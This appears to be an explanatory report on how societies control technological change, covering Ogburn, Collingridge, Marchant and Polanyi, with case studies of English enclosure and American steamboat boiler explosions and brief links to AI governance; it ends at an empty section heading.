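# Controlled and Uncontrolled Technological Change, and the Deployment of Advanced AI

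## What it means to control technological change

Technological change is the development of a new technique and its spread through society, including the resulting reorganisation of work and law. Invention often takes less time than the spread. A few workshops produced the first motor cars in the 1880s, but petrol stations, driving licences, traffic courts and commuter suburbs took decades more. Diffusion is the usual name for this spread into use, as distinct from a technology's invention or its performance in tests. Most of the effects that people later praise or regret appear during diffusion.

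In this report, a technological change is controlled when someone can observe its effects in time to alter its pace, direction or extent in response, and uncontrolled when no one can. Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Sociologists, legal scholars and scholars of technology have long studied the subject. It has become pressing again because companies and governments must now decide how quickly to release AI systems whose effects they can only partly predict.

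### Speed and control

The speed of a change does not show whether it is under control. The end of analogue broadcasting by America's full-power television stations in 2009 was both fast and controlled. Congress had set the date at 17 February, but moved it to 12 June after learning that millions of households could not yet receive digital signals. The internet also grew quickly, from 213 host computers in 1981 to more than 540 million in 2008, but with far less oversight. In 2008 the United States still had no comprehensive framework for privacy online. Slow change can also be controlled or uncontrolled. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to order lead out of petrol in 1973, and after more than two decades of deliberate steps, a ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. American settlers and lumber companies spent most of the nineteenth century clearing forests,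 and no general policy of conservation existed before about 1904.

Speed still matters because it limits how much people can learn while a change is under way. Workers developed lung cancer about twenty years after they began handling asbestos. An industry that adopted asbestos everywhere within ten years would have completed the change before the first evidence arrived. The economic historian Karl Polanyi went further, arguing that the rate of a change can matter as much as its direction.

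Controlling a technology's course through society also differs from technical control of a single AI system. Researchers in AI alignment try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists alignment among the technical features of the problem and defines governance more broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, develop, deploy and use AI. Either kind of control can succeed without the other. A perfectly obedient model could spread through banks, schools and police forces faster than anyone could assess the results. Conversely, a company that fails to align a model can still control its effects on society for as long as it keeps the model in the laboratory.

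### Four questions, and a fifth

To judge how far a particular change was under control, it helps to ask whether people could see its effects in time, change its pace, stop or reverse it, and revise the rules as evidence came in.

A government may have one kind of control over a technology and lack another. It may have excellent data on accidents but no legal power to act on them, or be able to halt sales of a product but not remove what is already in the soil. It may also write rules that it cannot easily revise. In 1990 the US Congress imposed graduated requirements on states with polluted air and tied them to the ozone standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed both the level and the form of the standard in 1997, the graduated requirements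 did not fit the new version, and years of litigation followed.

The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, divides the ability to act into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. This breakdown is useful because people often consider only whether a regulator has legal authority.

All four questions use the word "anyone", which leaves open a fifth question of who controls the change and for whose benefit. The Luddites show why this question matters. In the foreword to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), the philosopher Peter French describes how an armed gang broke into the home of a master weaver in Bulwell, in the English Midlands, on 4 November 1811 and smashed six weaving machines. The weavers said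 they objected only to "machinery hurtful to commonality", which French takes to mean machines that harmed the general population and over which it had no say. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence and sent the army to enforce the law, and at least 24 Luddites were hanged. The state had a great deal of control over the course of this change and used it to benefit the owners, but to the weavers the change was uncontrollable.

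The point applies today as well as in 1811. *Which Way* (Stirling, O'Donovan and Ayre, 2018) observes that the benefits of innovation do not arise automatically, least of all in a way that reaches people fairly. It also notes that military and security work is the largest single area of public investment in science and technology worldwide. Most of the people who live with the results of that investment did not choose its direction.

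### Ogburn and cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn gave an early and influential account of why societies respond late to technological change. He distinguished material culture (houses, machines, raw materials) from the customs, laws and institutions through which people use it. He called the customs and laws that adjust people's lives to material conditions "adaptive culture". He argued that machines usually change first and adaptive culture follows later. Cultural lag is the interval between the two, when old rules govern new conditions.

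Ogburn tried to measure one such lag in years, using industrial accidents in the United States. When people worked with hand tools, the common law of negligence worked fairly well, because accidents were few and an injured worker could sue whoever was at fault. Factories and railways caused many more injuries, and from 1841 American courts gave employers strong defences. An employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's negligence. Workmen's compensation eventually solved the problem by paying injured workers at a set rate without a lawsuit. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one.

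To estimate when the country needed compensation laws, Ogburn applied a 1913 death rate of about one per thousand to the roughly 3.5 million men who worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870, which gave 3,500 deaths for that year. He concluded that the country had needed the laws at some point between 1850 and 1870 and had got them by about 1915, roughly half a century late.

Ogburn's explanation for the delay holds up better than his arithmetic. Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884, so the idea was already available to Americans. He attributed the delay to state legislatures that met only every two years, emotional attachment to established custom, and class. Workers felt the need for reform, while the cost fell on wealthier people who gained nothing obvious from it.

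Critics objected to the way cultural lag is measured. Measuring a lag requires deciding when the old rule stopped fitting, which is in part a judgement about what injured workers deserved. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, the idea stayed plausible for so long because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis altogether because it presumes integrated cultures and a direction called progress, and because it fails as a causal explanation. Ogburn himself had conceded that the ends of a lag are often indeterminate, and that a proposal for reform does not prove that a lag exists. The concept is weak as a measuring instrument but still useful as a reason to look for the people who gain from an old rule.

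### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to solve the problem of lateness by acting sooner.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the two conditions from which Collingridge began. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology to prevent them. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its effects are unknown, and by the time they are known, it is hard to change. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could easily have altered its form or its use, but none of them could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that would run out. Decades later these effects were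 widely known, but hardly anyone could do much about them quickly. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) reprints Collingridge's summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Technology is hard to control in the late stage because of entrenchment, which means that so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Refineries, road networks, house prices and working hours all adjust to the car, so changing the car means changing them too. Parson adds a political mechanism, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it.

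Croy recasts the argument as a formal dilemma. People can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, which fails because prediction is unreliable, or by reacting to consequences as they appear, which fails because the technology has become too hard to change. Escaping the dilemma requires showing that one of these methods can work. Most writers had tried to improve prediction. Collingridge thought this hopeless, for a reason he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never finally justify a belief and can only look for its errors. In a decision under risk, the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known. Early decisions about a technology are instead made under ignorance, in which even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, so people can't calculate an expected gain.

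Collingridge therefore looked for ways to keep technologies easy to change. Since mistakes will happen, he argued, people should prefer technologies whose errors do little damage and are quick and cheap to detect and correct. He called such decisions corrigible. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features he took as warnings that a technology would be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes, the space shuttle and nuclear power. Manufacturers designed and sold 1,000-megawatt reactors before they had much experience of operating smaller ones, so they could repeat a design error across many expensive plants before anyone found it. A network of small generators costs more per unit of electricity if it forgoes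 economies of scale, but its owners can discover a mistake after building only a few.

Collingridge noticed that some systems hide their own errors. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners forecast high growth in demand to be safe, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears correct, so nobody learns whether insulation or smaller plants would have done as well.

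Croy's main objection to the remedy is that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that deciding how much of it to buy requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. The expense is also not always justified, since mistakes may be rare or trivial, and a less flexible route may be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy also doubts that "keeping options open" means much, because every decision closes some options and opens others.

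Collingridge's partial answer was that planners can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what conditions it will face. This seems right up to a point, since lead time and unit size are known at the design stage and planners can use them to rank designs by how hard they would be to correct. But planners can't work out from the ranking how much extra to pay for a design that is easier to correct, so Croy's objection still holds on that point. Croy makes a more modest proposal. Because knowledge comes by degrees (the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of any car in 1908), he proposes that developers keep some corrigible designs among the alternatives they pursue, and spend more on correction as the dangers become predictable.

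Experience since 1980 also counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma. Parson points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a radically new engine emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. Regulators began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they did catch up. In aviation and nuclear power, it is harder to foresee how disasters might happen, and there engineers built several independent layers of safety into a small number of closely watched systems. Collingridge had regarded nuclear power as the plainest case of his dilemma, but Parson cites its safety record. Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no projected deaths from radiation. Chernobyl in 1986 led to about 35 deaths soon after the accident and some 4,000 projected deaths from cancer. By comparison, American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 13,200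 deaths in 2010 alone.

Those figures rebut the charge that nuclear power is unmanageably dangerous, but they do not address Collingridge's other complaint, that its size and cost make a mistaken investment very slow to undo. Parson also qualifies the car example. Catching up counts as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay and the damage does not become irreversible first. He also identifies kinds of risk that have proved hard to manage, namely those that have newly discovered causes, depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or arise from diffuse, expansive and poorly defined capabilities. The risks of general-purpose AI fit at least the last two descriptions, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison with exhaust fumes.

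### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Collingridge's dilemma, by contrast, would arise even if technologies and institutions always moved at constant speeds. The standard statement of the pacing problem is *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Marchant argues that emerging technologies are developing at an accelerating pace, while the legal mechanisms that might oversee them are, if anything, slowing down.

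Marchant used counts to argue that technology was accelerating. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, grew from 606 sequences in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009, and the cost of sequencing had fallen about 100,000-fold in a decade. He argued that law was slowing by examining legislatures, agencies and courts in turn. Legislatures take up an issue when a crisis forces them to, and may not return to it for decades. When he wrote, every American environmental statute was past the date by which Congress was supposed to renew it. Agencies must support each new rule with more analysis than they once did, partly to survive challenges in court, a condition that administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and hear cases late. In 2001, the appeals court in the Microsoft monopoly case was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it called an eternity in the computer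 industry.

As a result, in Marchant's account, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. The Delaney Clause is an example of an obsolete rule. Congress passed it in 1958, when carcinogens seemed rare, to ban any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Evidence soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

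Marchant saw two ways to help law keep up with science, either slowing science or speeding up law. Based on history, he considered slowing science highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. Most of his proposals, such as expiry dates and scheduled reviews, are meant to make rules easier to revise.

The evidence for the two halves of the argument differs in quality. Counts of sequences, journals and patents measure laboratory activity and are weak evidence of how fast daily life is changing. Marchant supported the claim that law lags behind technology with a long list of experts who believe it, which shows that the belief is common. He acknowledged that scholars dispute how far ossification extends. He also acknowledged that slow law has benefits, because it gives people stability and because a rule written too early may lock in an inferior design.

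Some legal scholars think it is a mistake to picture law as racing against technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian specialist in law and technology, distinguishes four problems that people group together as lag. A new technology may call for a restriction that does not yet exist. It may also leave lawyers unsure how an existing rule applies, cause a rule to cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having the rule. None of these problems depends on speed, and they call for different responses. A court, for example, can settle an uncertainty that a legislature would take years to resolve. She would have courts, agencies and law reform bodies share the work, aiming to treat different technologies fairly as they change rather than to draft statutes that never become outdated.

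Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that the law is mostly ready already. The general rules of tort, contract and crime apply to new tools without amendment (fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud), and judges extend them case by case. Dickinson finds a recurrent cycle of wonder, fear and legislation, from the printing press to the lift to ChatGPT. Statutes passed out of fear codify guesses about a technology that is still changing, and the largest firms help to write them. Agencies then find them hard to revise. Dickinson therefore treats ossification as a reason to write fewer special rules, whereas Marchant treats it as a reason to write better ones.

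Ogburn's history of industrial accidents is awkward for this position. The common law of negligence was the kind of general, judge-made law that Dickinson admires, and judges adapted it to the machine age, at first in the employers' favour. State legislatures later weakened some of the employers' defences by statute, but Ogburn judged the results still far from satisfactory. In New York, one of the states that passed such a statute, the labour department looked into 902 accidents and found that 44 per cent of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Even under the amended law, an injured worker who could not get a settlement had to sue an opponent with more money. Dickinson allows that new law is sometimes necessary, so the disagreement is over how often. Because statute had already altered the law in New York, the figures there do not measure judge-made law alone.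 They do suggest that whether a right to sue is sufficient depends partly on who can afford to sue.

The same history also supports the critics' claim that law shapes technology as well as following it. Once compensation laws made injuries expensive, American employers spent money to prevent them. The frequency of accidents fell by about half in the five years after 1912 in a group of iron and steel plants covering about a quarter of the industry, although Ogburn warned against crediting the laws alone. In 1990, California similarly told carmakers to begin selling zero-emission vehicles by the 1998 model year, well before the industry knew how to do so at scale.

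### Technological determinism

These disputes rest on an older one about whether anyone steers technology at all. Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change. LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* distinguishes a hard version, in which technology governs how society is organised, from a soft version, in which technology drives progress but people may influence the outcome.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a famous case for the hard end in the 1950s. He wrote about "technique", which meant every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including methods of administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once efficiency is the test, people have no real choice, because whoever declines the more efficient method loses to someone who accepts it. He also argued that each technical solution creates problems that require further technique. The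 American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in 1977. He put less weight on necessity and more on drift, in which societies accept one innovation after another without deliberating and then rearrange their lives to suit the machinery.

Historians and sociologists of technology replied with case studies. In the best known, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker followed the bicycle through the late nineteenth century. Athletic young men prized the high-wheeled model for its speed and danger, while women and older riders wanted a safer one. For years neither design was plainly more efficient, because people disagreed about what a bicycle was for. The low safety bicycle eventually prevailed. By the time MIT Technology Review published *Prophets of Inevitability*, scholars in the field considered talk of inevitability laughable; close study of how technologies emerge reveals choices,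 negotiation and conflict. Public debate has not followed them. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* finds that nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, presents it as out of control at some level.

The case studies refute Ellul's claim that efficiency settles everything. They count less against Winner's objection that explaining every machine by the interests behind it implies that the machines themselves do not matter. Choices that were open when riders argued over bicycles may be closed once cities have been built around the car. Collingridge's dilemma fits both observations, since it predicts that a technology can develop in different ways early on but becomes hard to change later. It also suggests testing claims of inevitability by asking how much already depends on the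 technology and who would bear the burden of changing it.

Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation, a movement to bring foresight and public deliberation into research, constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, and so neglect his arguments about who has the power to decide. Collingridge wanted people who are usually left out of such decisions to have influence over them, and he distrusted experts who depend on the industry they assess. One of his examples was Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. The error was hard to expose because the field had so few independent specialists.

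Genus and Stirling also make substantial criticisms of Collingridge. They think the word "control" suggests a machine with one operator, and they prefer to speak of care, accountability and responsibility. Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence against well-funded opponents. His preference for small, reversible steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to require large changes soon. Genus and Stirling answer that many small steps can add up to a transformation, though they concede that the tension remains. They propose making decisions about innovation more democratic, but democratic deliberation takes time, which Marchant thought legislatures were already short of.

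## English enclosures: the same change slowed, then hastened

Enclosure turned land that English villagers had farmed and grazed partly in common into separate private farms. In an open-field village, each farmer held strips of land scattered across two or three large fields. Everyone followed the same rotation, left one field fallow each year and grazed their animals on the stubble after harvest. Villagers also had rights over the common, such as grazing a cow, cutting turf and furze for fuel, or digging clay and stone. Enclosure ended those rights, gathered the strips into compact holdings and put hedges or fences around them. The process went on for centuries, and in 1750, according to the Hoover Institution, more than a third of English parishes still had open fields and commons.

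Enclosure counts as technological change, though no single invention lay behind it, because it reorganised law and work around new methods of farming. A farmer who sowed turnips in an open field would have lost them to the neighbours' animals. On enclosed land, the same farmer could rotate wheat, turnips, barley and clover over four years, which restored the soil without a fallow year. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the most profitable method was large-scale sheep farming, which needed far fewer workers than ploughing.

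English governments tried to slow enclosure for about 150 years, and a later Parliament hastened it for about a century.

### The Crown against the enclosers

Parliament passed the first general statute against depopulation in 1489, under Henry VII. Its drafters complained, in a passage reprinted in *The Tudors*, that two or three herdsmen now worked in places where 200 people had once made a living. Twelve more statutes, seven royal commissions and many proclamations followed before the Civil War of the 1640s. The Crown's motives were partly practical. It raised its armies from small farmers, relied on them for taxes, and feared that evicted tenants would riot.

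Some of these measures were meant to reverse the change as well as slow it. Tudor Times' *The English Wool Trade* describes a 1514 proclamation that required owners to resume ploughing any land that was tilled when Henry VII came to the throne in 1485. Later acts limited flocks to 2,400 sheep (1533) and taxed sheep by the head (1549). An act of 1597 ordered owners in 25 counties to resume tilling the land they had converted to pasture during Elizabeth's reign.

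The Crown also held inquiries into enclosure. In 1517 Cardinal Wolsey, Henry VIII's chief minister, sent commissioners into the Midlands and nearby counties to record enclosures. According to the British revision site Save My Exams, 260 prosecutions followed, and wealthy landowners went to Parliament in 1523 to have them stopped. The Duke of Somerset, who governed for the young Edward VI, ordered another inquiry in June 1548 and put the reformer John Hales in charge, as Tudor Times' *Edward Seymour* recounts. Hales found it almost impossible to collect evidence because enclosers had their own servants sworn in as jurors. Some landlords escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture so that it would pass as tillage. In 1549 thousands of Norfolk peasants joined a rising led by Robert Kett, which the government crushed. Somerset's opponents accused him of having encouraged the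 rebels, and he was removed from office and later executed.

Enforcement depended on local gentlemen, many of whom were enclosing land themselves. In Edward Parson's terms, the Crown had legal authority but lacked administrative capacity. Li (2018) judges the laws of 1489 to 1549 ineffective, pointing to the enclosure riots of the 1530s and to Kett's rebellion. This unrest shows that enclosure continued and that people resented it, but not how much more enclosure there would have been without the laws.

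The early Stuart kings enforced the policy more strictly. The historian W. E. Tate, quoted in The Land Is Ours' *Halting and Reversing Enclosure in the 1630s*, dated an active campaign against enclosure to about 1607–1636. The historian E. C. K. Gonner found that the Crown fined some 600 people between 1635 and 1638. Offenders paid these fines, called compositions, to settle the matter. Where an owner paid but kept the hedges, the fine worked as a tax on enclosure. Mitrofanov, in *Government investigations into enclosures in England*, argues that the punishments that followed a 1636 commission under Archbishop Laud must have turned the gentry against Laud and the king. In 1641, Parliament abolished the Court of Star Chamber, one of the main courts that had restrained enclosers. The campaign ended with the Civil War, and a bill to revive it failed in 1656.

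### Enclosure by act of Parliament

Before Parliament intervened, landowners could enclose a whole parish at once only if all of them agreed. Without unanimous agreement, many exchanged and fenced land piecemeal. During the eighteenth century it became common for landowners to apply for a private act of Parliament, which could overrule owners who refused. Parliament passed 5,383 enclosure acts, most of them between 1750 and 1850.

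*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the procedure for enclosing a parish through Parliament. The promoters hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed the petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament a list of the parish's landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral. Parliament usually expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value to consent, but it set no official threshold until 1836, when it chose two-thirds. A committee of MPs checked the bill against the rules of the House. If the bill passed, commissioners (usually three) surveyed the parish, heard claims, laid out new roads and announced who would get which land.

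Once a parish had its act, the change could be quick. In Kingston Deverill, in Wiltshire, a centuries-old system of farming ended in just over three years, between the commissioners' first meeting in June 1782 and their final award in August 1785.

The landowners paid for the lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences in proportion to their holdings. The historian Michael Turner put the average cost at £12 an acre or more. At that rate the owner of 20 acres owed £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and had to find the money at once. Owners who could not borrow might have to sell. In Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish after its enclosure in the 1790s.

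### Polanyi on the rate of change

In *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi (1944) used the earlier enclosures to make a general argument about technological and economic change. He accepted that enclosure was an improvement. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land, and where owners kept growing crops on it, it yielded more food without reducing employment. Even sheep farming brought some new work, because cottagers could spin and weave the wool. He thought that probably no one could choose the direction of the change, but that governments could affect its rate.

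The rate mattered because evicted families needed time to find other work. If landlords pulled down houses faster than the cloth trade created jobs, families would be ruined before the benefits reached them. Polanyi therefore held that the net effect of a change depends on how fast it happens compared with how fast people can adjust. Economists have since put this comparison into formal models.

He rejected the usual reply that displaced workers find new jobs in the long run, because it assumes a working market economy, which in his view Tudor England did not have. He also argued that if the immediate effect of a change is harmful, people should treat the final effect as harmful until someone shows otherwise. He thought an official paper of 1607 summed up the conflict when it proposed that the poor man should have "Habitation" and the gentleman should be free to pursue "Improvement".

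Polanyi concluded that England came through the early enclosures without grave damage only because the Tudors and early Stuarts slowed them to a pace people could bear. This conclusion rests on the claims that enclosure was an improvement and that the Crown's resistance slowed it. There is far more evidence on the first claim, and most of it comes from the later, parliamentary enclosures.

### Harvests, rents and land ownership

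People who promoted enclosure at the time were sure that it was profitable. Arthur Young, the best-known agricultural writer of the period, claimed in 1808 that it raised wheat yields by half. In 1982 the economic historian Robert Allen tested that view with data that Young had collected from 231 farms in 1768–1770. He found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed parishes, and slightly lower yields in the enclosed ones. Rents, however, were higher on enclosed land. If rents rose and output did not, the landlords' gain must have come out of someone else's income, and Allen concluded that enclosure had greatly increased inequality. In later work he found that wheat yields were 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes.

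Heldring and colleagues think such comparisons understate the effect, because parishes chose whether to apply for an act. Owners who had already enclosed much of their land by agreement had less to gain from an act and probably had good yields. Their parishes raise the average yield of the group without acts, which makes enclosure by act look less effective.

To get around this, the economists needed something that affected a parish's chance of getting an act but had no other connection with its harvests, and they used the committees of MPs. MPs from a parish's own county and neighbouring counties usually sat on its committee, and some groups of MPs applied the rules more strictly than others. For each parish, the economists calculated the share of petitions that had succeeded among the nearest 350 parishes, leaving out the parish itself. They used this success rate to isolate the variation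 in enclosure that came from Parliament. The rate showed no relation to local wealth or population in 1525, to the land's suitability for wheat, or to whether MPs and nobles lived in the parish.

They took wheat yields for about 1836 from surveys the government made when it reformed tithes, and estimated that an act raised yields by 45 per cent. (This treats the logarithmic coefficient, 0.45, as a percentage. The exact conversion is about 57 per cent.) The estimate is imprecise, since the coefficient has a standard error of 0.19 and a conventional 95 per cent range of roughly 0.08 to 0.82. It also falls to zero when the calculation of the success rate excludes more than about the 100 nearest parishes, so it depends on fairly local comparisons.

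The 45 per cent figure applies only to parishes whose decision to seek an act depended on their chance of getting one. For all parishes together, Heldring and colleagues put the effect 75 to 78 per cent lower, at about 10 or 11 per cent, which is much closer to Allen's later result. A separate comparison of rents on charity-owned plots showed a rise of about a quarter after enclosure, which by a standard method implies a productivity gain of 7.5 per cent. Heldring and colleagues also question Allen's data, because nobody knows how Young chose his farms, and the only clue is that he met the farmers at the York races. Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate average gain in output, with large gains in some parishes.

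The two sides are closer on who gained. Heldring and colleagues estimate that an enclosure act raised the Gini coefficient of land values within a parish by 0.22, from an average of 0.74. This coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. Adding 0.22 to the average gives 0.96, close to a single owner, so the estimate either describes parishes that began with more equal holdings or is too high. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, a short account by the same three economists published by the Cato Institute, cites older research which found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in unenclosed ones. The three economists therefore disagree with Allen mainly about whether landowners gained from higher output or only at other people's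 expense.

After enclosure, a parish could grow more wheat while its poorest households became poorer. Wheat yields and land values do not measure what a cottager lost when he no longer had the right to keep a cow or cut fuel on the common.

Polanyi's test was whether people who lost their living could find another. Heldring and colleagues used the 1851 census to see where people born in each parish were living. Parishes with enclosure acts were more likely than others to be among the main sources of migrants to the industrial north. The researchers attribute this largely to geography, since most people moved short distances and acts were common in the Midlands and the north. Migrants from these parishes were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. The census was taken decades after most of the acts, so it doesn't show how people lived in between.

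### Did the Crown's delay spare the poor?

Polanyi was answering historians who thought the Crown had achieved nothing. James Gairdner argued that Parliament would not have kept repeating its acts if they had worked, and H. de B. Gibbins called them "utterly vain". Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still slow it down. This is logically sound, and it also weakens Li's argument from the riots. But Polanyi conceded that the laws never seem to have obstructed enclosure seriously, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they saved the country. He did not estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without them.

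Some indirect evidence supports him. Landowners would hardly have fought the prosecutions of the 1520s, or resented the fines of the 1630s so bitterly, if the policy had cost them nothing. But grain prices rose in the second half of the sixteenth century, which made ploughing more attractive again. Landlords would have converted less land to sheep pasture even if the Crown had done nothing, and it is difficult to separate the effect of the policy from that of grain prices.

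No study has measured the effect of the delay directly, and it is hard to see how one could, because it would have to compare England with an England in which the Crown never intervened. Some measures covered only certain counties, but if the government chose the counties where depopulation was worst, the others are not a fair comparison. Early agreements to enclose left few records, and historians have no sixteenth-century equivalent of the tithe surveys. Even the parliamentary evidence is of little help in judging the effect of speed, because Heldring and colleagues treat a parish enclosed in 1760 and one enclosed in 1825 alike. They estimate the effect of enclosing, not of enclosing quickly. Polanyi's general point that people need time to adjust is plausible without such a study, but his claim that the Tudors and Stuarts gave them enough time remains a conjecture.

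### Who controlled parliamentary enclosure

For the large landowners, parliamentary enclosure was a controlled change on all four questions. Surveyors mapped the land before anyone divided it. The owners decided when to petition and could wait if the terms looked poor. Parliament could amend a bill or stop it, and about a fifth of enclosure bills failed.

A cottager in the same parish had much less control. The notice on the church door gave warning of a bill, and anyone who expected to lose by it could petition against it. People could also take their claims to the commissioners and appeal to the courts. But Parliament measured consent by the value of land owned, so it did not count the consent of a family that owned none. Fewer than one person in ten could vote, and about 85 per cent of elections were uncontested. Many rights over the common rested on custom, with no document to prove them,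 and some of the people who lost such rights received no compensation.

Most historians now think the commissioners were honest and followed the law carefully. Their honesty does not answer the historian E. P. Thompson, who called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery" carried out under rules that property owners had made. Polanyi wrote that the rate of a change may depend on "us", which under the Tudors meant mainly the Crown and its ministers, and by 1750 meant the landowners and a Parliament sympathetic to them. The procedure also had no later stage for checking how the poor had fared and restoring the common if they had suffered.

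## Steamboat boilers: an American technology before and after effective rules

High-pressure steam engines spread along American rivers from the 1810s, while Parliament was still enclosing English parishes. Their harm was much easier to see than a cottager's loss of grazing, because boilers exploded at crowded landings and newspapers reported the deaths. Yet the United States had no effective safety rules for steamboats until 1852, 36 years after the first major explosion.

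### Why the boilers burst

Early steam engines of the type made by Boulton & Watt drew much of their power from the partial vacuum that forms when steam condenses. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), they normally ran on steam below atmospheric pressure, which is about 15 pounds per square inch. A high-pressure engine pushes its piston with steam at much higher pressure, then releases the steam into the air. It needs no condenser and produces more power for its weight.

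*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the western engine as crude but well suited to a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour. A large boat had up to seven cylindrical boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch wrought iron.

The stress in the wall of such a boiler is roughly the steam pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the wall's thickness. At 110 pounds per square inch, the limit Congress eventually set, the stress exceeded 9,000 pounds per square inch. Sound, cool wrought iron can bear several times that, but rivet holes, rust and bad metal reduce the margin. When the wall tears, the pressure drops and some of the water, already far above its normal boiling point, turns to steam at once, and this sudden expansion makes a burst boiler so destructive.

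Low water was a common cause of explosions. Iron near the fire can become red-hot and lose most of its strength when water no longer covers it. On early boats the main drive shaft worked the pump that fed the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings to save time, and the water level fell. As a result, most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews could also defeat the safety valve. It opened when steam lifted a weighted arm, and they could add weight or tie the arm down.

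### Explosions and deaths

Before 1853, no federal agency investigated every accident, so historians have pieced the figures together from newspapers, official inquiries and directories of lost ships. Death tolls are uncertain even for well-known disasters. The sources collected by US Deadly Events give tolls from 30 to 60 for the *Helen McGregor*, which exploded near Memphis in 1830.

Langlois and colleagues used the best available series for the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries. They published rates alongside estimates of the distance travelled by passengers and crew, which together imply these counts:

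| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–36 | 37 | 324 | 1.8 | 20 | 176 |
| 1837–44 | 74 | 777 | 6.0 | 12 | 130 |
| 1845–52 | 103 | 1,191 | 12.0 | 9 | 99 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 2 | 28 |

The table leaves out fires, collisions and boats that struck submerged trees. It shows that travel was becoming safer per mile well before 1852, while total deaths kept rising because traffic grew faster than safety improved.

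### Inquiries that led to no law

Local governments were the first to respond. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes a city inquiry whose recommendations the state legislature ignored. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and several other states followed. Mashaw (2008), a scholar of administrative law, explains that these laws achieved little because some contained almost nothing of substance and most steamboats crossed state lines. A federal court refused to apply Louisiana's law to a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh because the route passed through the waters of ten states.

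Congress first considered the problem in 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a bill died amid other business. In 1832 a House committee drafted a bill to license steamboats and test their boilers every three months. The committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate boat construction and did not press for its own bill. President Andrew Jackson asked for a law in 1833, and the Senate rejected the bill that followed.

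### The Franklin Institute experiments

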